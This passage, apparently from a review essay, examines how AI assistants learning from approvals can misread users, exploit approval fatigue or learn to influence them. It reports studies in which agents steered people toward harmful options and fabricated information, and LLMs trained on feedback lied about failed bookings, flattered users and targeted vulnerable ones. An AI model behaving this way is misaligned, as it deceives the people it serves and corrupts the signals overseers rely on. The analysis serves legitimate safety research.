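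Repetition makes the first assistant's error much worse. Suppose Ruth doesn't want automatic purchases, and the assistant asks her the favourable question ten times over several months. She will typically agree six times and refuse four. If the assistant ignores the wording and counts each answer as separate evidence, its belief that she wants the purchases rises to 0.97. With the correct model, the same answers lower that belief to 0.04, because four refusals to such a favourable question are strong evidence that she doesn't want the purchases.

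An assistant that correctly models the effect of its wording can avoid a biased estimate of Ruth's preferences, but the wording may still have affected what she just approved. Under the favourable wording, 30 of the 100 people authorise purchases they don't want, compared with 10 under the neutral wording, but 10 more of the people who do want the purchases get them. Which wording serves people better depends on how bad an unwanted purchase is compared with missing a wanted one. If the only goal is to learn people's preferences, the assistant should use the neutral wording, because a yes is then better evidence of what the person wants.

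The assistant also needs a way to estimate the figures of 90% and 60%. A developer could show each user one of the two wordings at random and would find that 45% agree to one and 75% to the other. That would prove that wording matters, but not whose answers it changed. If 80% of those who want the purchases and 70% of those who don't said yes to the favourable wording, the total would also be 75%, but a yes would justify only a 0.53 probability that the user wants the purchases. The developer therefore needs other evidence of what people want, such as how often they later return the goods or cancel the arrangement. If people form the preference while answering, even that evidence may partly reflect the wording they saw.

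### An experiment with agents told to steer

A request for approval often comes at the end of a longer conversation, and an agent can influence the answer throughout. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 233 people. Some participants faced financial decisions, such as which product to buy, and others faced emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options were a product that didn't exist, an excessive one and one that would make the buyer dependent on it.

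Participants rated the options before and after discussing the decision with an AI agent. One group talked to a neutral agent meant to serve their interests. Another talked to an agent with a hidden goal of moving them towards a harmful option. The third group's agent had the same kind of goal, plus manipulation tactics taken from the psychological literature.

| Share of decisions | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
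|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives different figures for harmful moves in the financial scenarios, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the agent that had only a hidden goal. The difference between the groups is therefore either 33 or 26.5 percentage points, which is large in either case. The figures for the emotional scenarios are consistent throughout.

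Giving the agent a list of tactics made little difference to how many people it swayed. An agent with only a hidden goal found its own ways to pursue it, so a rule against particular tactics might not prevent much steering. User satisfaction also wouldn't have revealed it. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of the people who talked to the agent with only a hidden goal found it helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked directly about one.

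Sabour and colleagues instructed these agents to steer people. The experiment therefore shows that agents can steer people in conversation, but not that an agent trained on approvals would start doing so. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people risking their own money might be more careful, or more hurried, than study participants.

The agent with tactics also influenced people by fabricating information, which it did in 3.9% of its replies about financial decisions. If Ruth approves a hotel because the assistant invented a glowing review, she has a false belief about the hotel, but her tastes and her way of answering haven't changed. She would reverse the decision once she learned the truth.

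Participants also rated the harmful options more highly after talking to the manipulative agents, which looks more like a change of preference than a single approval does. But the effect of a persuasive conversation may fade, and one rating before it and one after can't show whether it lasts. Sabour and colleagues told everyone afterwards what the study was about and which options were best. This protected the participants, but it would also have undone most lasting changes before anyone could measure them.

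### Approving out of habit

People also respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about risky permissions. Participants heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

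That last result helps to separate answers given out of fatigue from changed preferences. A new colour or layout gives people no information about whether an app should read their contacts. If it makes them more cautious, they had been approving requests because they had stopped looking, not because they had become more willing to share their contacts.

Developers of AI agents call this problem approval fatigue. In a report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identified it as a central weakness of confirmation prompts. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, repeated requests to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox also push users to switch off that protection altogether.

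By August 2026 the approval rate for Claude Code had risen from the 93% mentioned earlier to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action.

This difference suggests that people read plans but approve single requests without reading them closely, though it could also arise because plans are wrong more often. Most single requests are probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. An approval rate therefore can't show whether reviewers are careful unless somebody knows which requests should have been refused.

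Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If Ruth refused unwanted purchases as rarely as that, the assistant would learn very little from her approvals. Suppose she approves everything she wants, and the assistant starts with a 0.5 probability that she wants a given kind of purchase. An approval early in the session would raise that probability to 0.55, and one after 50 requests would raise it to 0.51. Ten late approvals in a row, each counted as separate evidence, would raise it only to 0.63. A refusal would be far more informative, so the assistant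 should give it more weight than a long run of approvals.

These testers were probably less careful than ordinary users. They worked in an environment set up for the study, where deleting a file hurt nobody, and they may have assumed that nothing in it could do harm. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which people reached the later requests. People who click quickly get through more requests, and Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random.

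Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was comparing its users with its own product, an automated checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. From 14 August, it made this checker the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans. Many users on those plans now see far fewer requests to approve single actions.

In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the checker let 17% through. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in most of the misses the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for instance because she had approved a similar action before. The sample is small, but it shows the assistant's problem in a deployed product, where approval of one action was treated as evidence that the user wanted another.

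Experienced users also approve more for a reason unrelated to tiredness. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had changed how they supervise, letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The difference may also arise because people who are comfortable with automation are more likely to stay for 750 sessions.

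For a user like that, blanket approval is a deliberate choice about how to work. It is still weak evidence of what she thought about any single action she allowed, and her interruptions would be better evidence of what she wants.

Bengio and colleagues favour relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates that it is reliable. This is sensible if reliability is judged by checked results. But a reviewer who approves everything gives the agent a record with no rejections, and an agent that counted those approvals as proof of reliability would gain more freedom the less attention the reviewer paid.

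### When asking more often does more harm

If every request uses up some of a person's attention, asking about harmless actions can make her miss a harmful one. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates this for a coding agent. An automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a reviewer. Turan tested the guard on 125 actions chosen to be difficult, having labelled 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

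The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she has handled C requests. After that, her reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%:

reliability after ℓ requests = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. Lowering the guard's threshold sends her more of the dangerous actions, but also more harmless ones, which make her less likely to catch the next dangerous one. Turan calculated the share of dangerous actions that got past both the guard and the reviewer.

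| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three reviewers, escalating everything is worse than escalating about two thirds. The safest share to escalate is still high, so the simulation doesn't justify having an agent rarely ask.

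The simulation used an assumed fatigue curve and had no human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from this assumption and calls for a study with real reviewers. The level of danger also depends on his own labels and on his guard, which was poor at telling these difficult actions apart. Three language models playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on which actions were dangerous.

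Turan's curve assumes a reviewer who starts by catching everything, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The testers also got worse over time, as his curve predicts, but they started below the lowest level his reviewer reaches. With reviewers like them, much more danger would get through than his table shows, and the best share to escalate could be quite different.

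Fatigue can also distort what an agent learns from its user's answers. Suppose Hedwig, the coding agent that asks less as approvals accumulate, sends its user so many requests on a busy afternoon that she starts approving them without reading them. Getting fewer requests afterwards may well help her concentrate on the rest, but Hedwig would now ask less often about the actions she approved while tired, with no evidence that they were harmless.

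An agent could reduce this error by recording how many requests came before each answer and how long the user took to respond, then giving less weight to quick approvals late in a long run of requests. But a quick answer isn't always careless. Ruth, for example, can approve her usual train immediately.

### Tired answers and changed preferences

The simplest way to test for fatigue is to ask again after the user has rested. If Ruth approved restaurant bookings all through a busy Friday, the assistant could ask about a similar booking on Monday, in neutral wording and with nothing preselected. If she refuses, her Friday answers were probably careless. If she approves again, the assistant has better evidence of what she wants now. To show that the bookings had changed her tastes, the assistant would need a record of them from before Friday and a comparison with people who hadn't had the same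 bookings, because tastes change for many other reasons.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that offer help unasked, came close to measuring such a change. Thirty people read logs of an agent's work over a simulated week. In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent always to get her confirmation before it adds a review session to her calendar. The agent gets her confirmation on the second day, but on the fourth day it adds a session first and tells her afterwards. Participants then said how they would want the next such task handled if they were delegating it themselves.

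Participants had also stated their own preferences before reading the logs, so their answers could have shown whether the way an agent acted earlier changes how people want it to act. Oh and colleagues report no result on this question for the human study, so the study gives no evidence that acting without permission makes people want to be asked more or less.

Participants' average trust in an agent fell from 4.43 to 3.43 out of 5 when it handled a task as requested, ignored the request once, and then returned to the requested handling. Trust fell even though participants rated the agent's last action as appropriate, at 4.71, and the tasks had gone correctly throughout. One explained that there was "no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior". Participants were only imagining themselves as the user, and real users might forgive more or less easily.

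Loss of trust can also make a user's answer misleading. Suppose the assistant books a restaurant for Ruth without asking, and the following week it asks whether to book another one that she would enjoy. She refuses because she wants to watch the assistant more closely for a while. If the assistant assumes she refused because of the restaurant, it will lower its estimate of how much she likes eating out, when only her trust in the assistant has changed.

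## When changing the user improves the agent's score

Ruth's habit of approving requests without reading them raises the assistant's approval rate, just as better suggestions would. If developers judge an assistant by approvals, it can score well by changing its users rather than helping them. Whether it learns to do this depends on how developers train it and choose between versions.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, examine learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they receive. Distributional shift is any change in a learner's data over time. For example, a system that learned to predict car crashes from summer data faces a shift when snow falls, though it didn't cause that shift. Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift*, or ADS, for a shift caused by the learner's own behaviour.

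One form of ADS, *covariate shift*, changes which cases reach the learner. Suppose an assistant serves 100 people and sends each the same number of suggestions to approve. Sixty are easy-going and approve 95% of them, and forty are picky and approve 60%, so the overall approval rate is 81%. The assistant then bothers the picky users with so many questions that half of them cancel. Among the remaining 80 people, the approval rate is 86%, although nobody has changed their mind and the suggestions are no better. The same thing can happen with one user's tasks. After two bad choices, Ruth may stop letting the assistant book concerts and use it only for train tickets, which she nearly always approves.

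The other form, *concept shift*, changes the answer the same user gives to the same request. Suppose all 100 people stay, but the picky ones gradually come to approve 73% of the same requests instead of 60%, which again brings the overall rate to 86%. Their preferences may have shifted, or they may have stopped reading the requests. The overall rate could also reach 86% if the assistant had learned to make better suggestions.

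ADS can be desirable. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen, so the system has changed its own data in the way its designers wanted. Ruth's assistant might ask her several times about meetings that clash with her flights, until she starts blocking out travel time in her calendar. The clashes then disappear from its data, and she is better off. A change in her tastes is harder to judge, because people disagree about which of her preferences should count.

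### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise, it is *hidden* from that learner. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

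Suppose that a year of roomier seats makes Ruth more likely to approve them, and that approvals count towards the assistant's score. The assistant then has an incentive to book those seats before she wants them. If the training algorithm credits each booking only with Ruth's reaction to that booking, the assistant can't learn that early bookings lead to more approvals later, so the incentive is hidden. If the company instead keeps whichever version of the assistant has the most approvals after a year, the incentive may be revealed. Even then, it may be that no version pursues it, perhaps because none happens to book enough of these seats or because the effect on Ruth is too small to notice among other influences.

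A well-behaved agent may therefore have an incentive to misbehave that its training has so far kept hidden. Developers who don't know this can accidentally reveal the incentive by changing the training method, even if they keep the same measure of performance. Tests may then fail to detect the revealed incentive because the learner is too small or hasn't trained long enough to pursue it.

Hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur by chance. It also differs from rewarding the agent for keeping people as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive, since they don't want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or new evidence. An assistant rewarded for preserving Ruth's tastes might avoid mentioning a restaurant she would come to love.

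### A prediction test and a prisoner's dilemma

Krueger and colleagues built two tests to find out which training methods reveal an incentive to a learner. The tests are simple enough that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed. In each test, a learner can score well in the intended way or by a shortcut that changes future data.

In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, both with an average of zero. Its loss is the squared error, so zero is the best guess for each number in the current round. But whenever its guess for the first number exceeds 0.5, the second number becomes exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the second number's variance from the next round's error, so it lowers the total error over time if that variance is above 0.25.

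The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. In the ordinary game, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent's reward depends on its current move and its previous one:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

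Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round, but it reduces the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues train the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so it passes the test if it defects. Cooperating counts as a failure because it means accepting a lower reward now to set up a higher one in the next round. Ruth's assistant would do the equivalent if it asked her questions with obvious answers, lowering its score today, to get her into the habit of saying yes.

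Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. The failures appeared when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then slightly alters settings such as how fast each learner adjusts. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer procedure adjusts or selects the learners while each one continues its own training.

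With large populations, learners trained this way often failed both tests. Each learner's training still took no account of the future, and the outer procedure scored learners only on the last round of each interval. But a learner that happened to cooperate throughout an interval entered the last round with a favourable history, so it tended to score well and be copied. Larger populations made such learners more likely to appear, and shorter intervals gave the procedure more opportunities to copy them.

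Failures occurred even when the procedure compared learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example in which five agents all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and the procedure replaces another agent with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2 and ranks last. Each defector benefits for only one round, so defection doesn't take over.

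These failures may occur because the outer procedure rewards results that build up over several rounds, or because it exploits the fact that an agent cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too. To separate these causes, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer procedure that maximised total reward over an interval. Agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round, so a longer horizon is enough to cause the failure.

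They tested the other explanation with Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. This agent counted only the current reward, had no outer procedure and chose a random action 10% of the time. In 3 of 5 runs it settled into cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

If the agent had been equally likely to have cooperated or defected in the previous round, regardless of its current action, it would have estimated a reward of 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent that mostly repeats its last action usually gets 0 for cooperating, having just cooperated, and −1/2 for defecting, having just defected, so cooperation looks better than it is. If the estimate for defecting becomes slightly higher, the agent defects several times in a row, earns −1/2 each time after the first, and soon returns to cooperating.

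Those five runs were part of a larger set of 30, of which 10 failed. All 10 failures needed a special start, with an artificial memory of defecting for −1/2 and a previous move fixed as cooperation. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. The Q-learning result therefore shows that a short-sighted objective doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect this failure to be common. It also shows that an agent can pursue a hidden advantage without planning, since this one only misread its own records.

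### Context swapping and the news recommender

If a learner can benefit from changing its surroundings, designers can move it before it receives the benefit. Krueger and colleagues call this *context swapping*. They run several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates in one copy gives up reward there, and the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Cooperators then score worse than their rivals, so the outer procedure stops copying them.

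Context swapping works fully only if there are more learners than steps between comparisons. Otherwise, a learner can return to a copy it has already changed before the next comparison. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, and every Q-learning run passed. The weakest result came from populations of 10 compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

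Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, and the recommender predicts which type of article she will click and puts one type at the top. Seeing a topic at the top makes readers of her type more interested in it (concept shift). They also become more loyal to the site in proportion to their interest in the top article, so the mix of visitors changes as well-served types visit more and poorly served types visit less (covariate shift).

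Each of 20 trials trained 20 recommenders, once with population-based training and once without it. The recommenders learned only to predict the next click, and population-based training selected among them by accuracy every 10 steps. Selection made them accurate sooner. It also made the readership and the readers' interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a site usually had only one type of reader.

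Faster learning alone might explain faster change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Recommenders under selection caused less change than the others below 60% accuracy and more change above it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. If so, a developer could find nothing wrong with a weak prototype of an assistant and then see the problem in a better version. The 60% figure comes from this simulation, and nobody has established a similar threshold for assistants.

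The simulation shows that selection can increase a change in readers that is already possible. It doesn't show that real recommenders change their readers, because Krueger and colleagues built that effect into it. The result also depended on starting with roughly equal numbers of each reader type and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

Context swapping didn't reduce the changes in this environment, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. In the two simple tests, the best behaviour is the same in every copy. Here, the simulated readerships start out alike but grow apart, so a recommender trained on one predicts poorly when it moves to the next.

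A personal assistant would have the same difficulty from the first day. A company could rotate its assistants so that none stayed with Ruth long enough to benefit from a habit it had taught her, but then none would have time to learn her tastes. A shared memory of Ruth would help, but it would also record the effects of earlier assistants on her. With one step per day and a comparison every 30 days, the company would also need more than 30 assistants and as many separate groups of users.

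### Choosing product versions by approval or retention

Companies often run A/B tests, in which they give a new version of a product to a random sample of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Repeated A/B tests could act like the outer procedure in population-based training, because the company keeps the versions that score well, whatever the reason for their scores, and builds the next ones from them. This parallel is an inference, not a finding of Krueger and colleagues.

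Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant tests two versions for a month. One asks only when it needs a decision. The other starts each session with a few trivial questions, such as whether to use her usual seat. By the end of the month, users of the second version have got into the habit of saying yes and approve 84% of larger purchases, compared with 81% in the other group. Neither version's training gave it credit for future approvals, but the company releases the second because its approval rate is higher.

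Random assignment doesn't prevent this. It ensures that the two groups were alike at the start, so the company can be confident that the version caused the difference. But the version caused it by changing the users, and that change is included in its measured success. Retention, the share of users who keep coming back, has a similar weakness because it reflects everything a version did to its users, including making them dependent on it. Later data also have covariate shift because they come only from the users who stayed.

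Such selection may well be weak. Choosing between two versions gives far less guidance than repeatedly replacing a fifth of a population, and Krueger and colleagues saw their failures mainly with large populations and short intervals. A company also releases few major versions a year, and its staff can reject one they find manipulative. But developers design many versions to raise the numbers that the test measures, rather than varying the product at random, so they may find an effective way to change users after a few attempts.

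OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a company choosing a model version based on users' reactions. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

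OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

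The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that puts more weight on retention. In that account, a version labelled "HH" internally won the A/B tests because its users returned more often, and managers approved it even though the team in charge of the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

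This case resembles the outer procedure in that users' reactions decided which version OpenAI released. But the update's training already rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so selection wasn't the only influence on its behaviour. The published figures also don't show that the update changed anyone. People might have liked it and come back simply because flattery is pleasant from the first message. The post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's initial statement, which acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

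OpenAI has since changed its selection rule, saying that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests look good. Human reviewers therefore matter more, and they need to recognise the problem before any measurement confirms it.

### Language models trained on users' feedback

The learners in the simple tests have one or two numbers to adjust. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied much larger learners in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They tested whether training language models on approval leads the models to influence the people who give it. They used models that are small by current standards, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies, and several rounds of training made highly rated replies more likely.

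The simulated users discussed four kinds of subject, and in each the easiest way to get a good rating was harmful:

| Subject | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal problems | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish and leave out its dangers |
| Travel and other bookings | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success or talk the user out of booking |
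| Whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user tried it |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agree even with extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared when Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

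The booking task is close to the work of Ruth's assistant. The model tries to make a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give poor ratings when they hear about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In other cases it tried to change the user's mind, for example by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in such weather. It sometimes ignored the failure and asked her for more information. The last two replies look like an assistant checking with its user, but an assistant learns nothing useful about what she wants from a question it asks to hide a failure.

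In most of these tasks, the model deceived or flattered the user without changing her preferences. The task on harmful activities comes closer to ADS, because the model's advice affects what the user does, and her experience then affects her next rating. But Williams and colleagues wrote the simulation so that the harmful choice led to a good experience, and call this set-up unrealistic. The result shows that training can reveal such an incentive when it is present, but not that the incentive is common in real conversations.

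Assuming that every user rewards harmful replies is also unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did in the conversations about personal problems. Even when only 2% of users were easy to exploit, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave harmful replies only to them. An average over all users would hide this almost completely. Tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed little or no change in many of the trained models.

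Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but this did little even when those examples made up 75% of the data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, and the filter often missed this. Blocking an assistant's obviously misleading requests might likewise leave subtler ones.

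When the trained models wrote out their reasoning before replying, they almost always cited the user's well-being to justify harmful replies. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

These models learned from conversations of one or two replies. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten replies, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The harmful behaviour in their main results doesn't require long-term planning, because lying about a booking gets a good rating immediately. Optimising only one step ahead would therefore not prevent such lies.

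The experiment also had no human participants. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides some of the missing evidence about people.

That paper reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet trusted the model more.

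The same replies can both change a real user's judgement and earn her trust, so an incentive to influence her can exist outside simulations. But being less willing to make up after one quarrel is not necessarily a lasting change in what someone wants.

Training on users' preferences may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through the training stages of three openly documented model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Most of it seems to arise before preference training, when the models learn from large collections of text and then from example answers. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, in which user feedback probably amplified a tendency that another reward had held back. But it means that a flattering assistant did not necessarily learn to flatter because flattery earned approval. To establish that it did, a developer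 would have to compare the assistant before and after training on approvals.

### Experiments that train an agent to ask

Several recent experiments directly train the agent's decision to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, the agent chooses to act or ask, while an overseer chooses to trust the agent or check its action. The overseer can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the overseer checks at the same step. Both receive the same reward, which penalises asking and checking as well as unsafe actions.

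In a small grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and the overseer learned to check there. They avoided every unsafe move and still completed the task, although the overseer knew only which moves were immediately dangerous. Overman and Bayati then trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as the agent and one as the overseer, on simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Training reduced the number of unsafe actions.

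They also prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards, the agent can't benefit from acting more independently when that harms the human. Their model lets the agent influence how often the overseer checks, but it fixes both players' rewards in advance, so the agent can't gain by changing what the overseer wants. That possibility is the one that matters for a preference shift. Also, the overseer in the language-model experiment was a trained model that shared the agent's reward, whereas Ruth can get tired and has interests that the assistant's score may leave out.

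Other experiments reward an agent for asking useful questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) trains models to decide when and what to ask in conversations about booking, ordering and scheduling, and rewards them for progress on the task. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a reward based on how much information each answer provides. Unlike a reward for approvals, this discourages questions with predictable answers.

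However, during training the information comes from a simulated user. When the researchers replaced the simulator with a much weaker one, the agent asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%. The weaker simulator sometimes gave answers that didn't fit what the user was supposed to want, so good questions earned little reward. Similarly, an agent could learn to stop asking tired people for clarification, because their careless answers make its questions look useless.

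Training can also change the kind of question an agent asks. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) sorts questions by how much effort they demand of a simulated user. The number of medium- and high-effort questions the agent asked rose early in training and then fell. Ruth would probably welcome easier questions, but a question can also be easy because it has one convenient answer, and a reward for low effort alone wouldn't distinguish such questions from other easy ones.

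Results in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) suggest that agents trained with rewards can handle questions worse than agents trained on examples of correct decisions. In the paper, a model has to work out which object a user means, sometimes by asking several questions. When two questions were needed, the version trained on examples answered correctly and at the right time in 86% of cases, while versions trained by two reward-based methods did so in 66% and 62%. When three were needed, the figures were 48%, 25% and 20%.

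*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studies agents that use software tools and train with simulated users who describe their needs incompletely. After training, the agents acted without confirmation, which the researchers warn could harm people in real use. An agent may skip confirmation because doing so is a sensible way to finish the task, as a side effect of the reward, or to avoid a refusal. Only the last case would resemble the child who avoids asking the parents.

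An agent can also learn when to escalate without any reward for how the user responds. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model to weigh the expected harm of an error against the burden of asking. If a wrong action is ten times as bad as a question, the model should ask whenever its chance of error is above 10%. After training on worked examples, it chose correctly in essentially every test, including on an unfamiliar kind of data. When it wasn't given information about its own accuracy, it invented estimates and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. This rule doesn't reward the agent for persuading Ruth to say yes, but the agent still needs a reliable estimate of its error rate, and a log of careless approvals would make that estimate too low.

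None of these experiments tests whether an agent that chooses which decisions to pass to its user learns to change that user. The researchers set the simulated users' needs in advance, and most of the scores measure whether the agent discovered those needs or completed the task. Even a perfect score would not show what the agent would do if some of its questions made later approvals more likely. Williams and colleagues did reward influence, but their models could not choose between acting and passing a decision to the user.

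A direct test could adapt the prisoner's dilemma to escalation. A simulated user would start with known preferences, and each trivial question would slightly lower the agent's immediate score while making the user more likely to approve its next real request. Researchers could train the agent on immediate results only, then also select agents by their monthly approval rates and see whether trivial questions became more common. If they did, researchers could next run an experiment in which some volunteers used the selected agent and others received questions on a fixed schedule. Asking both groups neutral questions several weeks later could show whether their preferences had changed or only their answers.

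## Whose judgement counts when the user's preferences change

Suppose researchers ran that last experiment and found that people who had used the selected agent came to prefer that it act without asking, and still did several weeks later. The agent would have left them worse off by their old preferences but better off by their new ones. Measuring the change more precisely wouldn't settle which preferences should count.

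Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model for such cases. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, in which a single fixed reward function scores every action. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

- a set of states s, such as which trips Ruth has booked and how much money she has left;
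- a set of evaluative states θ, covering anything in Ruth that affects how she judges an action, including her tastes, beliefs and moods;
- a set of actions a, here asking her, acting without asking, and doing nothing;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next s and θ after an action;
- a family of reward functions R_θ(s, a, s′), one for each θ.

The assistant's actions can therefore change Ruth's preferences as well as her bookings. Two of her reward functions may give the same action different scores, and the model does not specify which score to use.

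A reward function here means whatever a good preference-learning method would infer from Ruth in her current state, so it is closer to an inferred preference than to what she wants. A method that can't detect tiredness will record a new θ whenever she is tired, even if her preferences haven't changed. Carroll and colleagues accept this because they doubt that any method could fully separate preferences from moods and biases.

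Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the agent with one that does nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the sequence of θs that Ruth would go through if the agent took no action at any step. A policy *influences* her if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best under that objective influences her.

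These definitions require neither intent nor harm. An agent rewarded only for behaving randomly would have an influence incentive if its behaviour happened to change the user, even though it gained nothing from the change. Asking a question can also count as influence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. An assistant that asks Ruth to pick between two unfamiliar hotels may therefore give her a preference she didn't have.

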